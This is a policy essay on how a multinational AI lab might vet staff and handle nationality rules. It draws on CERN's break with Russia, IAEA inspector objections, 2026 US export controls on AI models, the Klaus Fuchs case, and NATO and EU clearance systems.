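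The error matters because arguments for a multinational AI lab rely heavily on the comparison with CERN. CERN has shown that thousands of people from rival countries can build and run very complicated machines together, but it has never had to test whether they could keep a secret. If its nationality rules work badly, some country gets fewer jobs than its funding warrants.

Chatham House, a British think tank, raises a related problem in its assessment of a CERN for AI. Researchers who test the leading companies' models might need to copy them, and the copies could spread before anyone had tested them properly, a risk that CERN's physics research doesn't carry.

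### Russia's removal from CERN

CERN excluded Russia in 2024 by institute, not by nationality. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status. It later decided to let the cooperation agreement with Belarus expire in June 2024 and the one with Russia expire that November. CERN users normally need a home institution, so people from Russian institutes lost their user status when the agreement ended, along with site access and any French or Swiss residence permits that came with that status. CERN put the number affected at fewer than 500. A Russian physicist with a job at a German university could keep working at CERN, and some of those at risk had already found posts outside Russia.

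CERN counted 1,033 users from Russian institutes at the end of 2017. Its list for the end of 2024 has no line for Russia but includes 305 people from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an intergovernmental laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, with which CERN kept its separate agreement. The 2017 list has no line for JINR, so the Russian total probably included its people, which would make the real fall smaller than it looks. Over the same seven years, the number of users from Chinese institutes rose from 266 to 472.

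CERN's policy was fairly coherent as a sanction, because it fell on institutes funded by the Russian state and mostly spared Russians who had already left them. It would make much less sense as a way to protect secrets. A physicist with a German contract and parents in Moscow kept full access, as did several hundred people from a laboratory on Russian soil, while scientists in St Petersburg who had opposed the war had to leave. Those who left took everything they had learned at CERN, which did no harm only because CERN had published the results anyway.

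A multinational AI lab should decide before it opens what happens to staff whose home state leaves or is expelled. CERN had more than two years between Russia's suspension and the final break, and it needed that time for other institutes to take over equipment and duties from the Russian groups. A lab in the middle of a training run could hardly wait that long, but dismissing forty engineers at once would damage the run and send them home with recent knowledge of its work. The lab could let direct employees stay if they moved to less sensitive work, though some member states would object to paying them.

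### Objections to individual IAEA inspectors

A state can also object to a particular person. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, the Director General sends the state the name, nationality, grade and qualifications of each proposed inspector, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object at any later time. In either case it does not have to give a reason, and the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the agency's Board of Governors. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, have three months to refuse, and an inspector counts as accepted if the state does not reply in that time.

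Iran has used this right most conspicuously. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it, Iran turned away 38 inspectors. The IAEA replied that it had enough others to carry on. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several more, reportedly French and German citizens, after their governments had criticised it at the agency's board. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, protested that Iran had removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there, including experts on uranium enrichment, though he acknowledged that the safeguards agreement allowed it.

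The number of inspectors is therefore a poor measure of the damage. An inspector who has visited the same enrichment plant for ten years will notice a moved pipe that a replacement with the same degree may miss. An objecting state knows which inspectors have this experience because it has watched them work.

UNSCOM faced a cruder version of the problem in November 1997, when Iraq expelled its American inspectors. UNSCOM withdrew most of the others rather than work with a team that Iraq had picked by nationality. All the inspectors, including the Americans, returned about a week later, after Russia negotiated with Baghdad. The withdrawal worked because UNSCOM had the Security Council's backing and the inspectors had somewhere else to go. An AI lab could not easily stop work for a week each time a member objected to someone.

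The IAEA's rule is reasonable because inspectors enter the state's plants and see its industrial secrets. In a multinational AI lab, the secrets would belong to all the members, so each could claim the same right over every employee. An engineer at a lab with ten members would then need the consent of ten governments to keep a job. A lab could instead let members submit objections in confidence, with reasons, and leave the decision to its director.

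The host state would have a veto anyway, because it issues the visas. CERN's convention leaves its members' laws on entry and residence unchanged. To give staff stronger protection, an AI lab's founding treaty would need to guarantee their visas.

### The US restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a host state could cut off foreign staff without changing their visas. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote to the AI company Anthropic on 12 June about two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer them to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States.

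US export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's country, even if both people work in the same California office. The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and certain refugees. An engineer from Britain or Canada on a work visa counts as a foreign person, just like one from China.

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign persons, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access. On 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls and Anthropic began to restore access. The settlement covered only those two models, and the department could send a similar letter about another model.

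Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, according to Homeland Security News Wire, which cites reporting by The Information. The companies objected, and an executive order that June did not include the proposal. A week before the letter to Anthropic, a presidential memorandum had taken a different approach, directing the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by helping to vet staff.

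Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, has since called foreign nationals at AI companies a possible threat to national security. According to Mint, she argued that a spy need not steal a whole model, because just learning what a company is working on and with whom is useful. She is right about that, since people can pass on a lot of training know-how in conversation, but Americans can do so just as easily.

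Mint reports her remarks alongside the October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. No court has yet tested the allegation, and Mint does not mention any link to a foreign government. The engineer was also a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so he was not a foreign person under export law and the June controls would not have restricted him.

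Homeland Security News Wire argues for a published framework that would vet foreign staff according to the risk of their work. It concedes that the risk is real. A model's answers can contain technology that export law controls, and someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a biological weapon may see such answers routinely. In its view, the government should look closely at people who run those tests or can access the model's weights, and leave most other foreign employees alone. This seems the better policy, although officials could fairly reply that a new framework takes months to set up and a dangerous model may be ready before then.

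The letter made no exception for allies, which is its most worrying feature for a multinational lab. If the US-based partnership that Belfield proposes had received the same letter, British and Canadian researchers would have lost access to a model they had helped to build. Functional immunity would not have helped, because it does not give staff a right to see anything. The lab would need an agreement with its host that exempts its staff from export controls, or at least gives the other members several months' notice. Even with such an agreement, a lab that relied on an American company's model for its daily work could lose access to it overnight.

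### How many researchers would such rules affect?

The leading AI companies do not publish their researchers' nationalities, so the best figures are indirect. The think tank MacroPolo traced a sample of the strongest authors at NeurIPS 2022, a major AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a stand-in for origin. Of those who worked at US institutions, 38 per cent had taken that degree in China, 37 per cent in the United States and the rest elsewhere.

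The sample is four years old and includes universities as well as companies. Inferring origin from first degrees also misclassifies anyone who moved as a child or went abroad for that degree. But if the companies even roughly resemble the sample, well over half of their best researchers came from abroad. A rule based on country of birth would affect nearly all of these researchers, while one based on the "foreign person" definition would affect fewer, because many have since become citizens or permanent residents.

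Abecassis and colleagues attribute the difficulties of companies such as Meta, which have plenty of chips and data, partly to a shortage of leading researchers. Their proposed partnership outside the United States and China would have fewer chips than its American rivals, so turning away good researchers because of their nationality would hurt it even more.

### Is nationality a good proxy for risk?

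The best reason to consider nationality is that some governments can put pressure on their citizens wherever they live. A state can threaten an engineer's parents, refuse to renew a passport, or offer a brother a job. The law may also require citizens to help. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all citizens and organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far that duty applies to people abroad, but an engineer who planned to return to China might not want to risk refusing. CERN staff need the Director-General's permission before they answer a government's request for information about the organisation. If an AI lab had the same rule, a Chinese citizen working there could find it impossible to obey both the lab and Article 7.

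A lab can also check nationality from a passport in a minute, while a proper background investigation takes months and needs cooperation from countries that may refuse it. Many states do not extradite their own citizens, so the lab's host country may be unable to prosecute an employee who leaks information and then flies home.

The main objection is that a passport is a poor measure of these risks. Pressure through relatives depends on where the relatives live. An engineer who has become a Canadian citizen but has parents in Shanghai is as exposed as a colleague with a Chinese passport, and more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Vancouver. A nationality rule would admit the Canadian engineer and exclude the Chinese citizen with family in Vancouver. It would also admit spies who are citizens of member states, as several spies in the wartime atomic project were.

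Suppose a lab could employ 3,000 people, of whom 300 are nationals of a rival state, and that one in 100 of the 300 would spy, against one in 1,000 of everyone else. Nationality would be a strong signal in this hypothetical case, with a tenfold difference in risk. The lab would expect 3 spies among the 300 and 2.7 among the other 2,700. If it excluded all 300, it would lose 297 honest people and still have nearly half of the spies. The rival would then presumably try harder to recruit from the remaining 2,700. If the difference in risk were a hundredfold, exclusion would remove more than nine in ten of the spies, at least until the rival adapted. Nobody has published reliable real rates, so the argument often depends on how large people imagine the difference to be.

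Exclusion can also send knowledge to the country it was meant to be kept from. In 1950 the US government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, over alleged Communist ties that it never proved. It then kept him from leaving the country for five years, partly in the hope that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led its missile development. He might have gone back in any case, but he had applied for American citizenship the year before he lost his clearance. The main lesson for a lab is that if it is going to keep someone away from secret work because of nationality, it should do so before that person learns anything from the work.

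People the rules do not formally cover may leave too. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions for economic espionage and related offences, which it ended after complaints that it had created a perception of bias. Near the end of that period, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought of leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and many who had thought of leaving may stay. But even if only a fraction of that share left, it would hurt an AI lab that had only a few dozen people able to run its largest training jobs.

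An excluded applicant to an international lab might also have nowhere to complain. National courts usually cannot hear employment claims against an international organisation, and the tribunals that replace them mostly serve existing staff. CERN's staff rules forbid discrimination by nationality among people it has already taken on. An AI lab that barred some employees from some rooms because of their nationality would need exceptions to such a rule, and would have to write them down and defend them.

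The case for nationality rules also depends on where the threat comes from. If it comes from a state outside the partnership, few of that state's citizens will be on the staff, and excluding them from the most sensitive posts would do the lab relatively little harm. Nationality rules would do little about Forethought's fear of a takeover by the United States, because no founding treaty is likely to exclude Americans, and a rule that allocates posts by contribution would give them the most posts.

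A lab could reserve most staff jobs for nationals of its member states, as CERN does, and justify this by the members' financial contributions. For the few teams that handle model weights or run the largest training jobs, it could ask all candidates, regardless of nationality, where their close relatives live, which governments could compel them to share information, and whether they expect to return home. Many of those who gave worrying answers would still be immigrants from a handful of countries, so complaints of discrimination would continue. But a Canadian citizen with parents in Shanghai would get the same questions as a Chinese citizen, and either could be cleared. Checking the answers of a researcher who had lived in three countries would mean relying on what other governments chose to disclose.

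## Klaus Fuchs and the reliance on another country's clearance

At the end of 1943 the United States admitted a team of British scientists to the Manhattan Project after Britain gave its word that it had cleared them all. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had been spying for the Soviet Union for about two years. He went on to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, and then to a senior post in Britain's atomic programme. Nobody identified him as a spy until 1949. Both governments have since opened many of their files on him, which show at most points who knew what and how much they told their ally.

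### A warning from the Gestapo

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933, when the Nazis came to power. He studied physics in Bristol and Edinburgh. In 1934 the German consulate in Bristol told the local police that he was a communist who had spoken for the party in election campaigns and had led a group whose task was to break up the Nazi Party. The information came from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. The report went to MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which kept it on file.

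The Gestapo correctly reported that Fuchs was a communist. British officials discounted the report because of its source, and a chief constable wrote that it was possibly biased. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the Gestapo had a motive to make trouble for refugees, but they could have checked the claim with other refugees who had known Fuchs at university. After his trial in 1950, the prime minister, Clement Attlee, said that officials had looked into the report and found no support for it, although the files contain no sign that anyone investigated it.

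If a rule had required someone to check every such accusation, whoever made it, the officials deciding on Fuchs's clearance in 1941 would have known that he had been an active communist and could not have dismissed the claim as Nazi gossip. The rule would have made no difference in 1934, when he was a student with no access to secrets.

### Clearance in wartime

Britain interned Fuchs as an enemy alien and sent him to Canada. After his release, Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham University, wanted him for Tube Alloys, the British bomb project. Clearing Fuchs proved difficult, and officials told Peierls not to reveal to him what the work was about. Peierls recalled answering that Fuchs would be useless to him without knowing exactly what the team was trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house" (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*).

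According to Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, a study based on MI5's files, Fuchs received his clearance despite MI5's concerns, with Peierls vouching for him. Other scientists with communist sympathies also got clearances during the war that peacetime rules would have denied them. The ministries in charge did not wait for the checks to finish. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, an essay on a history blog, describes Peierls taking Fuchs to meet a member of the project's technical committee before Fuchs had full clearance, and MI5 staff later expressing horror at the ministries' carelessness.

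This was a different failure from the handling of the Gestapo report. MI5 voiced doubts, but they were overridden because the project badly needed mathematicians. The decision is hard to call foolish, since Britain feared a German atomic bomb and most British-born physicists were busy with radar work, which was closed to recent refugees.

Fuchs had probably not started spying when he was hired, so no check at that point could have caught him doing it. A Soviet intelligence document quoted by Spartacus Educational dates his recruitment to August 1941, a few months after he joined Peierls. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* puts his first approach in late 1941, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, and Fuchs confessed only to spying from 1942. In the spring of 1941, a vetting officer could have found only his politics. Refusing him for his politics would have kept him out, but the same rule would have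 excluded a number of loyal scientists. A less drastic rule could have made wartime clearances expire, so that someone had to review them when the emergency passed or the job changed.

Fuchs became a British subject in August 1942. From then on, a rule that admitted only nationals of the partner countries would have let him in.

### The assurance to the Americans

Britain and the United States agreed in August 1943 to pool their atomic work. Fuchs reached New York with the British mission that December and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. A British government department paid his salary for most of that time, which made him close to a secondee.

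According to an internal FBI summary written after Fuchs's conviction, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, relied on an assurance from the British Supply Mission in North America that British security had cleared every member of the team before the journey. Groves's organisation gave the FBI Fuchs's name in March 1944, but only because the FBI had asked who was in the mission. Groves's organisation never asked for an investigation, and the FBI could not start one itself because, under an agreement of April 1943, it stayed out of matters involving the bomb project's staff unless the army requested help.

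MI5 had the Gestapo report on Fuchs and its own earlier doubts about him, while Groves had a general assurance and the FBI had Fuchs's name. In early 1944, when it became clear that Fuchs would stay in America, an MI5 officer advised against mentioning his communist leanings to the Americans. Groves complained in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that the British had not done the investigation their assurance implied.

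British officials cleared Fuchs after weighing a doubt about him against a shortage of mathematicians in Birmingham in 1941. The United States had far more physicists to choose from and might have weighed the same doubt differently, but it was told only that he had been cleared, not why. This would have been a problem even if MI5 had done its work perfectly, because any clearance reflects how much the government that issues it needs the person.

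Groves might have accepted Fuchs even if he had seen the file. In July 1943 he had ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, over the objections of army security officers who pointed to Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives. Groves thought Oppenheimer essential. Fuchs was less important, so Groves could more easily have turned him down or kept him in New York, away from bomb design. A ban on everyone born in an enemy country would have been much worse, since it would also have removed Peierls and Hans Bethe, the German-born head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

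The Americans had a second chance to investigate Fuchs in 1947. The new Atomic Energy Commission had taken over from the army, and the law now called for an FBI investigation of anyone due to see restricted atomic data. On 22 October a British office in Washington wrote to ask for clearance for Fuchs. The commission granted it on 7 November without asking the FBI for even a name check. Four days later he arrived in New York for a conference at which the three wartime partners, the United States, Britain and Canada, discussed which atomic secrets to release.

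By September 1949 the FBI had two records naming Fuchs in its files. One was a captured German document that listed him among communists and Soviet agents, and the other was a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician caught up in an earlier spy inquiry. A name check in 1947 might have found both if the FBI had indexed them by then. The FBI had an obvious interest in blaming the army and the commission, but the letters it cites are dated, and the commission did not dispute its own policy. Its general manager, when asked in February 1950, said it accepted British and Canadian clearances "just as they accept ours".

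The arrangement was reciprocal, which made it hard to impose stricter checks. If the Americans had insisted on investigating Fuchs themselves, Britain and Canada could have asked to investigate American scientists.

Information also got lost on its way from the Americans to the British. In 1942 the FBI searched the Oklahoma home of Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist who later joined the wartime project's laboratory in Montreal and then Harwell, the main British atomic research centre. Agents found communist books and pamphlets, and the FBI told the British security office in the United States. Kassimeris and Price report that the details did not reach MI5 until July 1950, apparently because of administrative errors. Pontecorvo disappeared with his family that autumn and later turned out to be in the Soviet Union. No one has produced evidence that he passed on secrets before he left.

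### The reviews at Harwell

Fuchs returned to Britain in the summer of 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell. Earlier that year Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the bomb project in Canada, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and MI5 was rechecking its files on foreign-born and left-wing scientists. In November an MI5 officer, Michael Serpell, wrote that the danger a refugee scientist might pose should now be "a prime issue", whatever the value of his work. Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, had also told MI5 that he was concerned about Fuchs.

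From January 1947 MI5 watched Fuchs for several months and read letters sent to Peierls. It found nothing, because Fuchs had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers. He stayed in his post and later resumed spying. Finding nothing in a few months is weak evidence about someone who might meet a contact only a few times a year, but MI5 seems to have treated it as enough. Nothing in the FBI's summary suggests that the Americans knew about the surveillance when they cleared Fuchs again that November.

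Harwell applied a stricter rule to other staff, dismissing three junior researchers in 1948 because of communist connections. If it had moved Fuchs to unclassified work in 1946, Britain would have kept some of its post-war research from the Soviet Union, though not the bomb design, which Fuchs had handed over in 1945.

### Decrypted cables and a confession

American codebreakers, later with British help, had been working since 1943 on Soviet intelligence cables in a project named VENONA. Some cables from New York described a source in the British mission. On 29 August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission gave the FBI a copy of a report that the source had passed on in 1944. Fuchs had written it. In September the FBI shared its information with the British, including the notebook, the German list, and the past Communist Party membership of Fuchs's brother-in-law in Massachusetts. The two services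 had not compared files on Fuchs until then, nearly six years after he joined the American project.

The cables were too secret to use in court, and intercepting Fuchs's post and telephone calls produced no evidence. In December William Skardon of MI5 confronted Fuchs, who at first denied spying, then confessed in January 1950. The police arrested him on 2 February, and on 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum. According to The National Archives, the conviction rested solely on his confession. If he had not confessed, Britain could have removed him from Harwell but probably could not have convicted him.

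Britain held Fuchs, so it decided when the FBI could question him. The FBI wanted to ask about his American contacts but could not do so until 20 May. The British Home Office refused access before the trial, during the period for an appeal and after that period ended. Both sides had a point. The FBI complained that the delay had seriously hindered its search, and Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, replied that he had passed on every lead and that a new interrogator might have ruined Skardon's relationship with the prisoner.

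### What Fuchs passed on and how much time it saved

While he was in Britain, Fuchs gave the Soviets his own calculations on gaseous diffusion, a way to separate the kind of uranium that can fuel a bomb. In New York, he reported on the plant the Americans were building for this process. At Los Alamos, where scientists discussed their work unusually openly, he passed on a description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions and a sketch. In that design, explosives squeeze a metal core until it detonates. After the war, he added what he knew of early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Together with material from other spies, his information helped the Soviet Union build what MI5 calls effectively a copy of the American design.

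Estimates of the time this saved vary, and they mostly cover Soviet espionage as a whole, so none can be credited to Fuchs alone:

| Estimate | What it covers | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| At least 18 months (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of the US Congress, 1951) | Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Pontecorvo together | What the spies had access to or admitted passing on |
| Two to three years (David Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb*, 1994) | All intelligence about the American bomb | Soviet sources, which suggest a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it |
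| Four to five years | The gap between Western forecasts and the actual test | Forecasts, with no separate measure of espionage |

The last figure is the least useful. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, notes that the Soviet test came four years before American intelligence expected it and five before the British did. Forecasters could easily have misjudged Soviet industry or uranium supplies, so spying may not explain the whole error. The Joint Committee had no access to Soviet records, and it counted Pontecorvo as a spy, which remains unproven.

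Holloway's estimate is the best supported. In September 1951, two years after testing its copy of the American bomb, the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. This suggests that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the American plans by about then, although they had also learned from building and testing the copy.

Fuchs could save the Soviets time on design, but they still had to make plutonium. Their first production reactor started up only in 1948, and the bomb followed about a year later. Fuchs told a British atomic official in January 1950 that the early test had surprised him, because he had not thought Soviet industry could build the necessary plants so quickly. His information was very valuable because it let the designers finish by the time the plutonium was ready. Stolen training know-how would likewise save much more time for a state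 with thousands of idle chips than for one still waiting for its first data centre.

A second source can also help by confirming the first. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, the Soviet security chief, suspected in 1941 that reports of Western atomic research were a ploy to lure his country into a costly dead end. Later reports from people who did not know of each other were harder to dismiss.

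### The American spies

Two spies born in New York also worked at Los Alamos with the approval of the US Army's own security officers. Theodore Hall, a physicist hired from Harvard at 18, told the Soviets about the plutonium bomb's implosion design before Fuchs did. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches of the moulds for its explosives. Investigators found Greenglass partly through Fuchs, whose courier, Harry Gold, had also collected material from Greenglass. The United States never prosecuted Hall, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s.

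Excluding the British mission would therefore not have kept the design secret. The project would also have lost some very good scientists, including Fuchs, who according to MI5 developed many of the designs, equations and techniques behind the first bombs.

The British mission at Los Alamos had only about two dozen members, one of whom was a spy, whereas the known American spies worked among several thousand colleagues. Defenders of nationality rules could cite this much higher rate in reply, but it is based on one person. Fuchs was also a refugee whom MI5 had already had doubts about, so his case is stronger evidence against hurried wartime clearance than against British staff.

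### The damage to cooperation

Some American politicians concluded simply that foreign scientists should not work on atomic projects. Senator John Bricker said he had always opposed using them and was now surer that he was right.

The McMahon Act, a US law of 1946, had stopped nearly all atomic cooperation between the two countries before Fuchs's arrest. It made atomic information secret from foreigners, including the wartime allies. By late 1949 there was some hope of reviving cooperation. Attlee told Parliament that November that talks with the United States and Canada had made good progress and would resume within days (Hansard, 1949). The three governments suspended the talks when Fuchs was arrested.

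Historians disagree about how much the Fuchs case affected relations between Britain and the United States. Kassimeris and Price cite the authorised history of MI5, which describes a crisis in the relationship. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, argues that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, and that the discovery of American spies softened the criticism of Britain. This second view fits the legal position better, because Britain lost a chance of better terms but had little existing exchange left to lose. It is impossible to know whether Congress would have approved those terms without the scandal.

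### Common standards and positive vetting

In March 1950 the FBI suggested to the US attorney general that a foreign service that cleared someone for American atomic work should send a report on its investigation, and that the person should fill in a questionnaire that the FBI could read. This would have addressed the weakness in Groves's position by letting the Americans see some of the reasons behind a clearance.

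Britain concentrated on improving its own investigations. Until then it had used negative vetting, which meant checking a name against MI5's records and investigating further only if something turned up. Under positive vetting, investigators would also make enquiries about people with clean records, including among their friends and family. In April 1950 the government set up a committee to study this. It reported in October, and ministers accepted its plan in November. The plan covered about 1,000 posts according to Kassimeris and Price, or about 700 according to Holmes, and left out more than nine-tenths of the atomic workforce. Even the existence of the enquiries was to stay secret. The committee thought the FBI's long forms and open police questioning would be "repugnant to British thinking".

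Positive vetting did not quite address the failure in the Fuchs case, which had prompted it. The old name check had turned up MI5's record of Fuchs, but officials explained the record away or decided that they needed him too much to turn him away. More thorough enquiries might have confirmed that he had been a communist, but officials would still have had to act on that finding.

The policy soon changed again, mainly to satisfy the Americans. During talks with the United States and Canada on common security standards in 1950 and 1951, the British delegation proposed that nobody should see classified atomic information without passing an open enquiry into their loyalty, character and background. This went much further than the secret plan ministers had just accepted. It would cover far more people, the government would have to defend it in public, and candidates would have to answer a direct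 question about communist associations.

In Cabinet papers that Holmes quotes, the vetting committee stated its motive openly in August 1951: "We want the Americans atomic secrets". It warned that without the direct question Britain would almost certainly lose any chance of American cooperation, but admitted that the United States might keep the McMahon Act unchanged whatever Britain did. Ministers agreed to the proposal that month, and Winston Churchill's incoming government announced the new system in January 1952.

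Congress loosened the law a little in 1954 and lifted most of the restrictions on Britain in 1958. By then Britain had tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs, so it had more to offer the United States and needed to learn less from it. The vetting reforms may well have been necessary for lifting the restrictions, since American officials had insisted on them, but they were not enough by themselves.

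As Holmes describes them, the common standards governed how each country investigated its own people. If they had existed in 1943, Groves would have known that someone had questioned Fuchs and his friends about communism, but he would still have had to rely on Britain's judgment of their answers.

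## Who vets whom when members distrust each other

Under common standards, each government knows what to ask, but someone has to check the answers, and most of the evidence is in the files of the candidate's own country.

### Why clearances are national

To vet a researcher from Lyon, an investigator would want French police, tax and military records, and anything French intelligence knows about the researcher's friends and travels. France would not normally share these with a foreign body, because its privacy laws may forbid it and an intelligence file can reveal an informant or a tapped telephone. The researcher can authorize the release of bank statements and university transcripts, but not of intelligence files.

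The home state's advantage shrinks when people move abroad, as AI researchers often do. Under an archived Canadian manual, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Security requirements for the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, a national of another NATO member can get a NATO clearance only from their own country, however long they have lived in Canada. A Dutch engineer who left the Netherlands at 22 and has spent twenty years in Toronto would need a Dutch clearance, although most Dutch records about her would stop at graduation. The Dutch authorities could ask Canada for help, but Canada would decide how much to tell them.

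A multinational lab could arrange vetting in at least five ways. The home state could vet its own nationals, the host state could vet everyone, a lead state could vet everyone, the lab could vet staff itself, or several states could each have to approve each candidate.

### The home state vets and the others accept

NATO and the European Union both use this design. Under the Council of the European Union's *security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013), as amended in 2014, the Council's secretariat sends a recruit's questionnaire to the national security authority of the recruit's country. For access up to the secret level, that authority checks identity, nationality, and police and security records for at least the past five years. For top secret access it normally goes back ten years and also looks at finances, education, employment and military service.

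The authority then reports the outcome on a standard form. In a favourable report, it gives an assurance that it knows of "nothing adverse" that would call the person's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability into question. The secretariat may then authorise access up to a stated level and until a stated date. If the authority gives no assurance, the recruit can ask the secretariat for a hearing. The secretariat can also ask the authority for an explanation, though national law may prevent the authority from giving one. If the authority confirms its answer, the secretariat must refuse access.

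Under NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020), each member investigates its own nationals and confirms their clearances to NATO. The same procedure covers staff NATO employs directly and staff seconded by governments, so even direct employees are vetted by their home state.

The common standards leave a lot to each country. Under the EU rules, even top secret vetting includes an interview with the candidate only where national law provides for one. Under NATO's directive, debts or a vulnerable relative need not prevent a clearance if the person's loyalty is otherwise undisputed, and a second, non-NATO nationality does not automatically rule one out. Both NATO rules are sensible, but an ally that receives only confirmation of a clearance can't tell whether the home state had a doubt and set it aside, as Britain did with Klaus Fuchs.

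The EU secretariat can't grant access to someone whose home state has refused to give a security assurance, though it can suspend access for someone whose home state has given one. If the home state withdraws its assurance and confirms the adverse information, the secretariat must withdraw access. In a multinational AI lab, the same rules would give governments back much of the power that direct employment was supposed to take from them. If Vladimir Yakimetz had needed a Soviet clearance for his UN job, Moscow could have stopped his work by withdrawing it, whether or not he was on secondment.

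### Herman Simm

Herman Simm, who had been a Russian spy since 1995, was Estonia's national security authority from 2004 to 2006. He was responsible for exchanging classified documents with NATO and the EU, and for certifying the Estonian officials who needed to see them.

The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* gives the fullest public account of Simm's case. Simm had been an officer in the Soviet police, or militia, and a KGB informant. He became Estonia's police chief in 1994 and lost the post in May 1995. That year Valeri Zentsov, a former KGB officer living in Estonia as a businessman, recruited him for Russia's foreign intelligence service. Simm joined the defence ministry in August and received top secret access in November, so he was already spying when Estonia first cleared him. His later handler was a Russian officer posing as a Portuguese citizen.

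Investigators established that Simm had collected 24 documents containing Estonian state secrets and 362 classified documents from other states and international organisations. None of those listed was top secret, although he was cleared to that level. He had also collected at least 2,908 unclassified internal documents. In February 2009 an Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison.

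An Estonian security official called Simm a "gold-card operative" because of his access (RFE/RL, 2009). NATO's damage assessment is classified, but Der Spiegel reported that it ranked him the most damaging spy in the alliance's history (*NATO Report Concludes Estonian Spy "Most Damaging in Alliance History"*).

Other countries' checks did not catch him either. *Simm had security clearance in 2007* (Withers, 2008) reported the Estonian interior minister's statement that Simm had passed very serious checks that year and that NATO partners had also vetted him exhaustively. The minister had an obvious reason to stress how thorough the checks were, and he did not say what the partners' vetting involved. The partners may have had little to find, because the KGB's Estonian branch left no lists of its officers or agents in the country when it closed in 1991. Moscow therefore probably had better records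 on Simm than Estonia or any of its allies.

The Security Police say that Simm collected personal information that could help Russia find other Estonians to recruit. A clearance office has plenty of such information, because candidates tell it about their debts, their drinking and their relatives abroad. The Security Police do not accuse Simm of clearing other spies.

### The host state vets everyone

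A lab could instead send every recruit to the host state's security service. All recruits would fill in the same questionnaire and face the same standard, and the host could keep checking their police records for as long as they lived in the country.

Existing rules offer only partial precedents for one member vetting another's nationals. EU rules allow a national authority to investigate foreigners if its own law permits, and NATO rules allow a member to clear another member's national who works for a contractor. When NATO renews a clearance for its own staff, the host state also searches its records at the home state's request.

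The host country knows little about people who have just arrived. Britain normally expects five years' residence before it grants its standard clearance for secret material (SC), and ten years for its highest clearance (DV). A new AI lab could not wait that long for most of its foreign staff. The host would have to ask their home states about them, and might get only the home states' assurances, which host vetting was supposed to replace. It could vet foreigners much better if they had already worked in the country for a decade.

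The host's intelligence service would also acquire files on the private lives of the other members' best engineers. Members might worry less about this if the lab were in a small neutral country, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, but that country's service would have fewer contacts abroad to help it check a foreign engineer's past.

### One lead state vets everyone

In the partnership that Belfield proposes, the United States would be both host and lead state, so its security agencies would vet everyone. But the lead state may not host every site. Forethought would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. If the United States vetted all the staff, its investigators would have to question a technician's neighbours in Germany or Japan about the technician's habits, and would need those governments' permission.

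Having a single lead state vet all staff has practical advantages. One agency can compare all the files and notice that two applicants have named the same suspicious referee. There is also only one clearance office for an adversary to penetrate, although a spy like Simm in that office would endanger the whole lab.

The United States has already offered AI companies some of this help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the government's letter to Anthropic, gave agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to set up partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting but do not have to. The memorandum does not set a vetting standard, specify which employees the agencies would check, or assign the final decision to either the company or the government. It also creates no enforceable rights, so an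 engineer who lost access because of an agency's report could not use the memorandum to challenge the decision.

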